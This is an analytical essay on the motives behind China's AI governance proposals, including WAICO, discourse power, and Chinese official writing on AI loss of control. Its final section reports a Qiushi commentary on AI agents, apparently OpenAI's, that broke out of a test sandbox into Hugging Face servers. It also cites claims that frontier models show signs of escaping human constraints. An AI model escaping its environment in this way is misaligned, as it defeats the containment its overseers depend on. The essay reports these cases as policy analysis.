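# Strategic motives behind China's AI governance diplomacy

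## What China has proposed and how motives can be inferred

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Since October 2023 the Chinese government has proposed several international arrangements for governing the technology: a statement of principles, a United Nations resolution, a programme of action and, in July 2026, a new intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai. Whether other governments join, ignore or oppose these arrangements depends partly on what they think China wants. Some observers think China is trying to shape global rules in its own favour. Others think Chinese leaders worry about dangerous AI and need partners to manage it, and still others think they mainly want customers and friends among developing countries.

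### Four proposals in three years

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In this short, non-binding statement of principles, China asks states to keep AI under human control and respect one another's sovereignty, objects to exclusive blocs that hold back other countries' technology, and calls for a larger voice for developing countries.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, meaning the training, infrastructure and technology support that help poorer states use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, as Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun noted (Li and Xie, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Such resolutions are recommendations, so this one too is non-binding. China followed it with a "group of friends" at the UN and its own capacity-building plan,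 and in October 2026 published a report on two years of work under that plan.

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event where China announces much of its AI diplomacy, issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The plan's thirteen points range from digital infrastructure and data supply to technical standards, safety and capacity building. The preamble to Xinhua's text, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential international public good that brings both great opportunities and great risks. States can adopt any part of the plan or none of it.

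China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea and warned that AI could become the privilege of a few countries and companies. Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that preparations were speeding up by June 2026. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

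Unlike China's earlier proposals, WAICO is founded on a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. Their obligations look modest so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonizing technical standards, making systems work with one another, and supporting open-source development. Neither account mentions inspections, limits on what a member may build, or penalties. The organization is outside the UN system, as the business news outlet Caixin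 Global noted, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces. Three days later, Guo said China had been the first to ratify it and would now work to get the organization running.

### Who the founding members are

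Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a diplomatic grouping of developing countries in which China includes itself. WAICO's 29 founders include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which are not Global South states on any usual definition, although commentators have often described all the founders that way.

The Foreign Ministry named only five of the other signatories in its announcement. The most complete list is in Sputnik Serbia's *Русија, Кина, Србија и још 25 држава основале Светску организацију за сарадњу* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, but its list fits the regional totals of 10 African and 12 Asian countries in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) and includes all six post-Soviet members that the RCC names. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*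 (2026) reports that eight more states signed at the end of July.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
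| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

Those signatures bring the total to 37. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported that the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, so the ministry evidently treats the later signatories as founders too. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July, and neither did India.

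China has invited every country to join WAICO, so the membership reflects who chose to accept at least as much as whom China wanted. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether China wants an anti-Western bloc, as the inclusion of Russia and Iran might suggest, or a development club, as Lesotho and Togo might. Thailand's prime minister spoke warmly of WAICO at the opening of the 2026 conference, but Thailand was not among the July signatories.

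### Three readings of the same conduct

Xi's speech at that opening, on 17 July 2026, contains some support for each of the main interpretations. Li (2026) reported the speech for Xinhua in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*.

On one reading, China wants to influence the rules for AI. Xi called for closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards, and criticized the "overstretching" of national security in AI, a long-standing Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology exports. A state that hosts the organization where others negotiate those rules is well placed to shape them. For *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) interviewed George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, at the conference. He saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains.

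Other passages can be read as showing concern for safety. Xi asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, and he urged states to become more aware of risk. If Chinese leaders are sincere, they have a reason to cooperate even with rivals, because an accident or a misused system in one country can harm others.

Development and markets are further motives. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Chinese companies stand to gain where such projects lead to sales. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Annelotte van Beek, two researchers in the Netherlands, argue that American restrictions on advanced chips exposed China's risky dependencies and gave it the practical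 goal abroad of overcoming the limits on its development and avoiding isolation. Many of the Chinese experts they surveyed in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025) recommend looking for partners in the Global South, having found the West unwilling.

These readings are compatible. A government can fear dangerous AI, want to write the rules against it, and hope that its own firms sell the compliant products. China may also have no single motive. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe Chinese AI policymaking as highly contested, with many actors involved despite the central government's influence. A diplomat who wants votes at the UN, an official who worries about accidents and a city government that wants investment can all support the same organization. The Shanghai Municipal Government's account of the conference, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), puts the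 deals first in its title and treats the signing of the WAICO agreement as one major outcome.

### Inferring a motive from an act

Outsiders cannot observe the Chinese leadership's motives directly, so they have to infer them from its conduct. An act helps distinguish between two motives only if it is more likely under one than the other. Checking whether an act fits a motive is a much weaker test, since most acts fit several.

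A calculation with invented numbers makes the difference plain. Take an observer who considers only two possibilities, a China that wants influence and a China that wants safety, and who starts with even odds between them. The rule for updating is:

odds after the act = odds before the act × (chance of the act under influence ÷ chance of the act under safety)

Suppose China announces a new governance initiative, and there was a 90% chance it would do this if it sought influence and an 80% chance if it sought safety. An observer who started with even odds would move only to 90:80, or about 53:47, in favour of influence. The observer has learned almost nothing about China's motive, because the announcement was almost as likely if China sought safety as if it sought influence.

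Suppose instead that China lets foreign inspectors examine its most advanced AI systems. An influence-seeking China might have a 5% chance of accepting this, since inspection exposes secrets and brings little prestige that easier gestures would not. For a safety-seeking China, the figure might be 40%. It would also hesitate, but it would get something it values, especially if others opened their laboratories too. Acceptance is therefore eight times as likely from a safety-seeking China, so even odds move to 8:1 in favor of the safety motive.

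Students of international relations call an act a costly signal when a state with different motives would be unlikely to take it because of what it would have to give up. Xi's offer of 5,000 training places costs money, but a state seeking influence would pay for the goodwill and one seeking markets would pay for the future customers, so the expense alone does not make the offer a costly signal of either motive.

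Guo, in Cao and Sun's report, said that China's quick ratification of the WAICO agreement showed its sincere wish to set up the organization and its firm commitment to doing so. The ratification is strong evidence that China wants WAICO to exist, but almost no evidence of why. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and signed the agreement in its own largest city, and it would have ratified early under any of the three motives. Joining the consensus on the 2024 resolution is similarly weak evidence of a state's motives, because governments with quite different aims accepted the same text. China's focus on capacity building is slightly better evidence, because a state concerned only with catastrophic accidents would probably have spent its effort on something else.

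Refusals are also evidence, though often weaker. With the same invented numbers, an influence-seeking China declines inspection 95% of the time and a safety-seeking one 60% of the time, so a refusal moves even odds to about 61:39 in favor of influence. That shift is noticeable but far from proof, and it assumes that somebody made an acceptable offer. Repetition can also mislead. Ten independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 90 to 80, would move even odds to more than 3:1, but ten speeches drafted from the same talking points are closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

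Conclusions about motive also depend on the observer's starting odds. Suppose China accepts inspection, which is eight times as likely if it wants safety as if it wants influence. An observer who began at 9:1 for influence ends at 9:8, still slightly favouring influence, while one who began at even odds ends at 8:1 for safety. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, and different starting odds probably explain some of the disagreement among China specialists. States also know that others are watching. A government that wants influence has good reason to imitate one that wants safety wherever doing so requires little sacrifice. This makes the act more likely under the influence motive and therefore weaker evidence of a safety motive.

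The two motives can also coexist, though the example treats them as alternatives. It is therefore better to take each motive separately and compare a China that has it with a China that lacks it. One act can make two motives more likely at once, as the training places may do for influence and markets. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the motives would lead to different actions, for example where a safety measure would slow China's own laboratories or lose a Chinese firm a sale. Nobody has real probabilities to put into the formula, but it is useful for making analysts consider what a state with some other motive would have done in the same position.

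### The word *anquan*

Language also makes motives harder to infer, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" for harm that systems cause through accident or malfunction, and "security" for matters involving attackers, enemies and the protection of the state. Chinese speakers can specify which they mean, but official statements often use *anquan* alone.

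Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace the Chinese term translated as both "safety" and "security" through Xi's speeches. They argue that Xi uses it to cover the proper working of the technology, the protection of the people it affects, and national security. In 2018 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must ensure AI is, in their translation, "safe, reliable and controllable". The English version of the July 2026 speech has "secure and controllable". An English reader might see a shift from engineering towards national security, but the Chinese wording shows no such shift. In 2015 Xi said that "security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security". If "safety" replaced "security" in both places, this statement about the strength of the state would start to sound like one about careful engineering.

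China's 2022 rules on synthetic media require providers to label deepfakes, which most governments would see as protecting the public. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the same rules also serve to maintain control over political content online.

A promise to make AI *anquan* is therefore weak evidence of concern about dangerous systems, because a government that cared only about political stability would make it just as readily. More specific wording narrows the possible meanings. Loss of control (失控), for example, is the risk that AI systems act outside human direction and cannot be corrected, so a Chinese text that refers to it is much harder to read as a statement about censorship or foreign spies.

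## The view that China seeks discourse power and control over rules

Discourse power (*huayuquan*, 话语权) is the ability to set the terms, agenda and norms of international debate so that others accept them. The Communist Party has openly made it a national goal, at first mainly in culture and news, and later in economic rules and the internet. Analysts who read China's AI diplomacy as a bid for influence can therefore start with what the party tells its own members, which is usually better evidence of its aims than what it tells foreigners.

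### From a complaint to a party goal

According to a 2022 *Lexicon* entry from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the last character of the Chinese term for "discourse power" can mean either "right" or "power". A country that seeks the right to speak wants to be heard, while one that seeks power over discourse hopes to change what others think and which rules they accept. Chinese writers have used both senses. Lu Wei, who later ran China's internet regulator, wrote in 2010 that China should help every country to have equal discourse power. In 2017 Zhang Zhizhou of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Central Party School's newspaper that China already had the right to speak and legitimate channels for speaking, and now needed the power.

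Chinese theorists took part of the idea of discourse power from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who argued that accepted ways of talking about a subject both reflect power and produce it. *The Concept of "Discursive Power" and the Transformation of Chinese Foreign Policy* (Denisov, 2020) notes that they changed the idea substantially when adapting it to Chinese foreign policy. The international relations scholar Zhao Kejin traces a native tradition back to the founding of the Chinese Communist Party in 1921. *The Right to Speak* (Kania, 2018) compares discourse power to soft power, the ability to get one's way by attraction, but argues that China also wants a practical capability to change the structure of the international order.

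According to DigiChina, academic use of the term "discourse power" began in the late 1990s and grew quickly between 2004 and 2010. Journalists used the term loosely in those years. Stella Chen's *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of party language, cites a 2000 *People's Daily* commentary on the weak position of Asian art and a 2003 Xinhua report on carmakers. The subject became more urgent in 2008, when unrest in Tibet brought strong foreign criticism of China's human rights record. Officials and communications scholars increasingly attributed such criticism to China's weak discourse power.

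The earliest official document in which DigiChina found the term "discourse power" dates from 2011, when a meeting of the party's Central Committee listed it as a way to promote Chinese culture abroad. Xi took up the term in a 2013 speech to propaganda officials, where he also complained that Western media controlled world opinion. In May 2021 he told the Politburo that China needed discourse power that "matches our comprehensive national power and international status".

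A long-standing complaint is that China has the world's second-largest economy but its discourse power "is not commensurate with its hard power", as the South China Morning Post's *Why China lacks discourse power* puts it. China seeks discourse power partly for defensive reasons. Kania argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to counter talk of a "China threat" and Western ideas that it sees as dangerous to its rule, including human rights. The Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese think tank, finds it hard to separate the call for a new "system of discourse" from China's rejection of democracy and human rights as universal values.

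The term "discourse power" is also now so common that its appearance in a text about AI can mean very little. DigiChina quotes a vice president of the carmaker Geely who used it in 2020 when talking about mastering key technologies, and an aircraft maintenance manager who claimed to have earned discourse power with a new way of renovating cabins.

### Institutional discourse power

A more specific version, "institutional discourse power" (制度性话语权), entered party language in 2015. It means discourse power that a state holds through votes, posts, agenda control and rule-writing in international bodies. The Central Committee met that October to approve proposals for the next five-year plan, and in its communiqué (Fifth Plenum, 2015) it called on China to take an active part in global economic governance, supply international public goods and raise its institutional discourse power. China Daily's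 *制度性话语权(zhiguxing huayuquan)* (2015), published in November, introduced the term to English readers as a new phrase for China's capability to influence the direction, decisions and implementation of global economic governance. The newspaper mentioned the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the BRICS development bank, both headquartered in China, as ways to fund other countries.

The 2015 phrase concerned the economy. The academic article *Shaping AI's Future?*, written before China's 2023 initiative, explains why AI looked more promising as an area in which to shape the rules. Even as its economy grew, China struggled to reshape the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose norms had been established for decades. AI had hardly any norms or institutions yet, so a country that moved early could help create them. The article describes China's broader wish to change from a "norm-taker"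 into a "norm-shaper", but it also identifies a second motive for AI governance, which is the government's need to manage the technology's effects at home, including job losses that could threaten social stability.

Kania quotes Xi urging the Politburo to speed up "China's global discourse power and rule-making in cyberspace", and reports that Chinese experts wanted the country to lead the process rather than only take part in it. Some Chinese specialists now apply the same reasoning to AI institutions. *The R&D Support System for Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Wang Lijun, 2026) recommended that China build and lead a global governance body to share the benefits of development and contend for international discourse power. Wang works at the China National Institute of Standardization, and the article appeared seven months after Li Qiang proposed WAICO. It shows that a specialist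 inside the state system could recommend such a body for two of the motives at once, although one researcher's advice does not prove the leadership's reasons.

This evidence makes it very likely that influence is one of China's aims. Its leaders would have little reason to set influence as a goal for their own officials, in documents meant mainly for domestic readers, if they did not want it. It is harder to tell what rules China would write if it had more influence, and whether it has other aims.

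### An index of discourse power in AI

In *The Path of Enhancing China's Discourse Power in Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Pan and Li (2025), information scientists at Peking University, set out to measure each country's discourse power in AI. They start from the view that countries are competing ever more fiercely for this power, and they want China to obtain a share "commensurate with national strength", which is close to Xi's wording of 2021.

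They divide discourse power into academic, industrial and rule-making dimensions and collect variables for each. To combine these into one score per country, they use two methods of calculation and two of weighting, and compare the results of the different combinations. One of the calculations, TOPSIS, begins with two imaginary countries, one with the best value on every variable and one with the worst. It then scores each real country by its distance from both:

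score = distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

A score of 1 means that a country matches the best on every variable. The other calculation, set pair analysis, compares a country with a benchmark by sorting their relation into agreement, opposition and an uncertain middle. The researchers either weight all variables equally or use the entropy method, which gives more weight to variables on which countries differ more. If every country published a similar number of papers but only a few had posts in rule-making bodies, the entropy method would give more weight to the posts.

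Wang and colleagues conclude that China has a clear advantage in industrial discourse power but room for improvement in academic discourse power. They identify rules as an important area to work on.

The arithmetic may have contributed to that advice. In an invented example with equal weights and scales from 0 to 1, a country that scores 0.7 for academia, 0.9 for industry and 0.4 for rules has a TOPSIS score of 0.64. Another 0.1 in industry would raise that to 0.66, and another 0.1 in rules would raise it to 0.68. For a country that is already closer to the best than to the worst, the score rises most when the weakest dimension improves. The method ignores how difficult each improvement would be, and winning foreign governments' consent to a rule may be much harder than selling another product.

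The study's premise is better evidence of motive than its scores. The researchers treat rules as something that countries win or lose, and present their work as a guide to where China should concentrate its efforts. They are academics, not officials, but their framing is common enough in Chinese scholarship that others have built similar measures. For example, *自主知识体系建构视域下中国人工智能国际学术话语权评价研究* (Wang Xu, Xie Fang and Liu Pengrui, 2026) assesses China's academic discourse power from AI papers alone.

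Chinese institutions do not always describe China as lagging. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) reported that an AI governance index released by a Fudan University centre in July 2026 put China second in the world. But the index is about how countries govern AI, and a country can govern well by its own standards without persuading others to copy it.

### From control at home to rules abroad

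Critics outside China worry more about how it would use influence than about its desire for it. Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, made this argument for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organization that defends freedom of expression, made a similar one that August. Yaqiu Wang wrote on the subject for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, and *The Strategist*, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), published another version after Xi's July speech. Together, their arguments link censorship inside China to the rules it proposes for everyone.

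The argument starts with the party's control of information. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) points to China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. Developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter their models' output.

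International norms can make the Chinese Communist Party's control over information harder to defend. If the accepted rules for AI included a right to information and free expression, Chinese practice would violate them, as would a Chinese model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. The same model would comply if the rules let each state decide such matters under its own law. The party therefore has reason to favor the second approach even if it doesn't want other countries to adopt its system.

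China's proposals fit that interest. Yaqiu Wang notes that the 2023 initiative appeals to sovereignty and also calls on states to accept one another's legal jurisdiction. The 2025 action plan calls for protecting privacy and data security but does not address access to information or freedom of expression. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants global rules to mirror the party's own.

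In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Caster argues that China favours talks among governments over multistakeholder governance, which also includes companies, experts and civil society. Talks among governments exclude the groups most likely to object to censorship.

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to spread the rules it prefers. Basu expects China to build a preliminary consensus there and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Caster describes a slower process in which institutions bring governments together, train their officials and set technical standards, gradually shaping what people accept as best practice. WAICO could help China without replacing any existing body, because its members could promote Chinese approaches in more important ones.

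Chinese AI products may spread the same norms. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers abroad build on these models because they are cheap. Yaqiu Wang cites research by the China Media Project on a Ugandan chatbot built from Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Basu sees technology exports and UN diplomacy as complementary: the exports increase China's material power, and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate.

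The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* adds a motive that is more technological than ideological. It argues that China's calls for openness are self-serving because the country still needs foreign chips, models, talent and research. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to these because it needs them at this stage.

The first steps of this argument are the best supported. The domestic rules are public, Chinese documents repeatedly emphasize sovereignty, and a government that censors at home clearly gains from norms that permit censorship. The claims about what WAICO will do are more speculative, because Basu wrote before the organization existed and Caster wrote three weeks after its founding. Veronika Blablová, in the same CEIAS collection, doubts that norm-setting is the right starting point for understanding WAICO. She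 sees it mostly as a way to bring together projects that China was already running with individual countries, though she thinks it might also give China a standing group of supporters at the UN.

The evidence from products shows an effect more clearly than an intention. A Chinese company that must train its model under Chinese censorship rules will probably export some of that censorship whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it. Basu also acknowledges that content controls have spread mainly for domestic political reasons, in democracies such as India as well as in authoritarian states. Some members of WAICO may have shared China's views on sovereignty before they joined.

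Yaqiu Wang also points out that China promotes inclusive governance but has often been reluctant to endorse commitments made outside its preferred forums. One of Wang's examples, that China did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, is weak because the convention was then open only to the Council's members, the European Union and non-members that had helped to draft it, and China was none of these. China's refusal that month to endorse a document on military AI at a summit in Seoul is better evidence, since dozens of countries did endorse it. At the next summit, in early 2026, the United States stayed out of the joint declaration as well, so such a refusal does not necessarily come from a wish to protect authoritarian rule.

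China may also seek influence without gaining it. In May, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institution China was proposing. The July signatures made that judgement out of date, but signing a cooperation agreement falls well short of accepting Chinese norms. According to The Strategist, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it, even among those that wanted binding rules.

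### What Chinese diplomats talk about at the UN

If China wants to change the rules, its UN speeches are an obvious place to look for evidence. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), two researchers at the University of Łódź in Poland, collected 794 Chinese-language documents from the website of China's UN mission, covering 2024 and 2025. They coded passages, such as sentences or paragraphs, for seven themes: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security, and hegemony and the West. They then counted how often passages coded for AI were also coded for each of the other themes.

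AI was a minor theme, appearing in 322 of the 8,451 coded passages. Because a passage can contain several themes, AI was paired with another theme 412 times. Development accounted for 40% of these pairings, governance for 29%, security for 13%, and the category "hegemony and the West" for under 2%. Adding references to the United States to that category raised its pairings with AI only from seven to eight.

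Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło emphasize the link between AI and development. But Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject, so a fairer test is whether a theme appears more often with AI than in general. The last column below divides each theme's share of the pairings with AI by its share of all passages coded for something other than AI.

| Theme | Share of passages not coded AI | Share of AI's pairings | Ratio |
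|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 7.9% | 29.4% | 3.7 |
| Development | 34.0% | 40.0% | 1.2 |
| Economy | 7.6% | 7.0% | 0.9 |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| Security | 23.7% | 13.1% | 0.6 |
| Society | 23.9% | 8.7% | 0.4 |

By this measure, China's talk about AI stands out for its focus on governance. Development is only slightly more common than usual, and security is much less common. The comparison is rough, because passages and pairings are different units and many of the speeches come from meetings that others had called to discuss AI governance. Still, the result fits the influence reading better than the raw percentages do.

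The low figure for hegemony needs similar care. The paper gives three different counts of passages in that category, 196 and 415 in the text and 232 in the table, although the share is small on any of them. Criticism of the West also does not always name it. One Chinese speech quoted in the paper attacks "small circles", China's term for groups of like-minded states, usually led by the United States, that write rules without the rest. Coders have to judge whether a passage like that counts as talk of hegemony.

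Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found no discussion in the speeches of cross-border data flows, intellectual property, the dominance of private companies, or China's use of AI for surveillance and algorithmic control at home. They found little about how anyone would enforce the principles. Phrases such as "people-centred" and "benefiting all humanity" recur without clear definitions. The researchers call this ambiguity deliberate and say it helps China gather broad support without committing itself to specific legal standards.

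This view may be right, but counting words in speeches cannot establish it. Word counts show what a government emphasizes, to which audience, and how that changes over time. They don't establish motive, because diplomats write speeches to persuade. China would have good reason to keep talk of hegemony out of its speeches whether or not it wanted to dominate AI governance. Vague principles are normal in a forum where nearly 200 governments have to accept the text, and few states use their time at the UN to describe their own surveillance. Coding American, French and Indian speeches in the same way would show whether China's omissions are unusual.

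The researchers leave open how far China's support for the UN reflects a real preference for inclusive governance and how far it reflects the choice of a favourable venue. Their data do not settle the question.

### Discourse power and sincerity

Much of the case against China is weaker if states normally seek discourse power, and Chinese scholars write as though they do. In *日本参与人工智能国际规则制定探究*, a study of Japan's part in making international AI rules, Jiang and Zhang (2026) argue that discourse power is one component of state power, and that every state has to get its own interests and preferences into global governance if the resulting rules are to suit its development. They say that China and the United States are competing for discourse power over AI, and that India, Brazil and other countries with weaker technology are also trying to take part.

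Jiang and Zhang, both at Fudan University, describe Japan as a second-tier AI power that compensates with skilful diplomacy. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's information ministers in Takamatsu and presented draft principles for AI research. It followed with a fuller draft in 2017, whose nine principles included transparency, controllability, safety and privacy. Japan hoped that the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would build on this draft. Japanese officials then worked to align the AI principles of the G7, the OECD and the G20. They also promoted their own framework for moving data across borders, starting with bilateral trade agreements and aiming to extend it to larger groups of like-minded countries.

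Critics describe China using similar methods: it offers a draft early, hosts the meeting, carries the text from one forum to the next and attracts others to its domestic model. Jiang and Zhang say Japan's approach raised its discourse power, but they also report that Japan is extremely cautious about military AI because of its history as the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack and as a former aggressor in Asia. In their account, Japan wants influence and also means what it says about dangerous weapons.

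American officials are at least as frank about wanting influence. Basu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, saying in New Delhi that "we want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack". Basu also compares China's aims with how the United States shaped internet governance to suit its values and its companies. Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, likewise treat liberal and state-centred rules as rival models, each with promoters in international bodies.

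The comparison with Japan shows that seeking discourse power does not prove China insincere about safety or development, since the same reasoning would prove Japan insincere too. But Caster and Yaqiu Wang object mainly to the content of the rules. A norm that leaves free expression to each government threatens it whether or not Japan also drafts rules. Someone who thinks all rule-writing is equally self-interested can still prefer one set of rules to another.

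Chinese writers combine rivalry with shared concerns. The article *全球人工智能治理博弈下中国的战略困境与路径选择*, on China's strategic dilemmas in AI governance, includes the contest for discourse power in one of those dilemmas, but also sees common ground among states on preventing risks and on ethical limits. Seeking discourse power is easy to reconcile with sharing these concerns. A government that feared loss of control over AI would need other countries to accept limits as well as its own laboratories, and for that it would want as much discourse power as it could get.

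## The view that China wants cooperation on AI safety

AI accidents and misuse can cross borders, so a government that took these risks seriously would want its rivals to be careful and to warn it quickly when something went wrong. It would need their agreement for either. Observers who believe Chinese leaders are worried about these risks therefore take their calls for cooperation more or less literally.

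Self-interest alone could lead Chinese leaders to want cooperation on AI safety. The Communist Party works hard to keep companies, officials and the army under its control, and it would have as much to lose as any government from AI systems that nobody controls. The evidence that its leaders think this way comes mostly from their speeches, the party press, and China's dealings with the United States in the second half of 2026.

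### How "loss of control" entered official language

Xi's older formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", gives little indication of whether he worries about AI escaping human control. He went a little further at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he spoke of risks and challenges "never encountered before" (前所未遇), according to Zhang Xin's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. In January 2026 he warned the Politburo about loss of control over future technologies in general. On 8 July he told a national science conference that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent.

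Nine days later Xi spoke of loss of control (失控) in his speech at WAIC. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects specialists' comments on the speech. One of the specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, calls the remark Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems going wrong. Xi also chose to say it in public, whereas outsiders see only summaries of what he tells the Politburo.

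In the same speech Xi asked countries to pay close attention to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The first term literally means "born within" and the second "derived". An inherent risk comes from the AI system itself, such as when it behaves unpredictably or deceives the people testing it. A secondary risk comes from how people use the system and the effects of that use, such as fraud or lost jobs. A later commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, makes the same distinction. The writer wants to improve the "inherent" safety of AI agents and defuse the risks "derived" from their applications.

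Arcesati sees the distinction as a hint that Xi may be worried about flaws in the design of models. It is only a hint, because bias and ordinary security holes are also inherent problems. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group finds it significant that Xi gave safety a prominent place, along with a call for an early warning system. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it in a list. Lu links the change to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier.

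State media put much less emphasis on loss of control than foreign specialists did. Neither Li's English report for Xinhua nor Xinhua's commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) contains the phrase, though the commentary does use the familiar "safe and controllable". Two days after the speech, a *Qiushi* website commentator (2026), in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, explained Xi's wish for AI to "run steadily" by pointing to biased algorithms, information cocoons and the misuse of data. This coverage gives little sign that the leadership wanted officials to start worrying about runaway AI that week.

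### What *Qiushi* published

*Qiushi* discussed human control several times in 2026, but its writers meant different things by it. The day before Xi's speech, it printed Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), an essay on keeping technology as a human tool. Wen Ping fears that people will give up their own judgement to algorithms, and sees a deeper danger that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge it. The essay proposes laws, ethical review, corporate responsibility and better public education, and does not discuss AI systems that resist their operators.

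A week after the speech, the *Qiushi* website published a quite different commentary, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). It discussed AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, which had broken out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong Yan compared them to an exam candidate who escapes from the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary explained how an agent with no ill will can combine hundreds of small, harmless-looking steps into a path its designers never imagined, and used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips. It included the computer scientist Yann LeCun's sceptical view, but concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

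Zhong Yan then blamed the United States, arguing that its market-led policy paid too little attention to safety and so let AI "derail". The accident was useful to China in an argument with a rival, but Zhong Yan's explanation of the risk could still be sincere, and many Western safety researchers would accept it.

The boldest passage appeared in the print edition of 16 November, where Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that "frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints" (前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing Yuan warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that no single country could control such risks or respond to them adequately. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), published on the online forum LessWrong, reported that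 Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Sheehan's judgement concerns the wording and the outlet. The warning's publication is a reasonable sign that the idea has become acceptable at a high level, because an essay on global governance in the party's main journal is unlikely to mention a threat to human survival by accident. The journal's website also reissued the section with the warning on 27 November, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). *Qiushi* is written largely for party members. Anyone who trusts such texts as evidence for their calls for discourse power should give this one similar weight.

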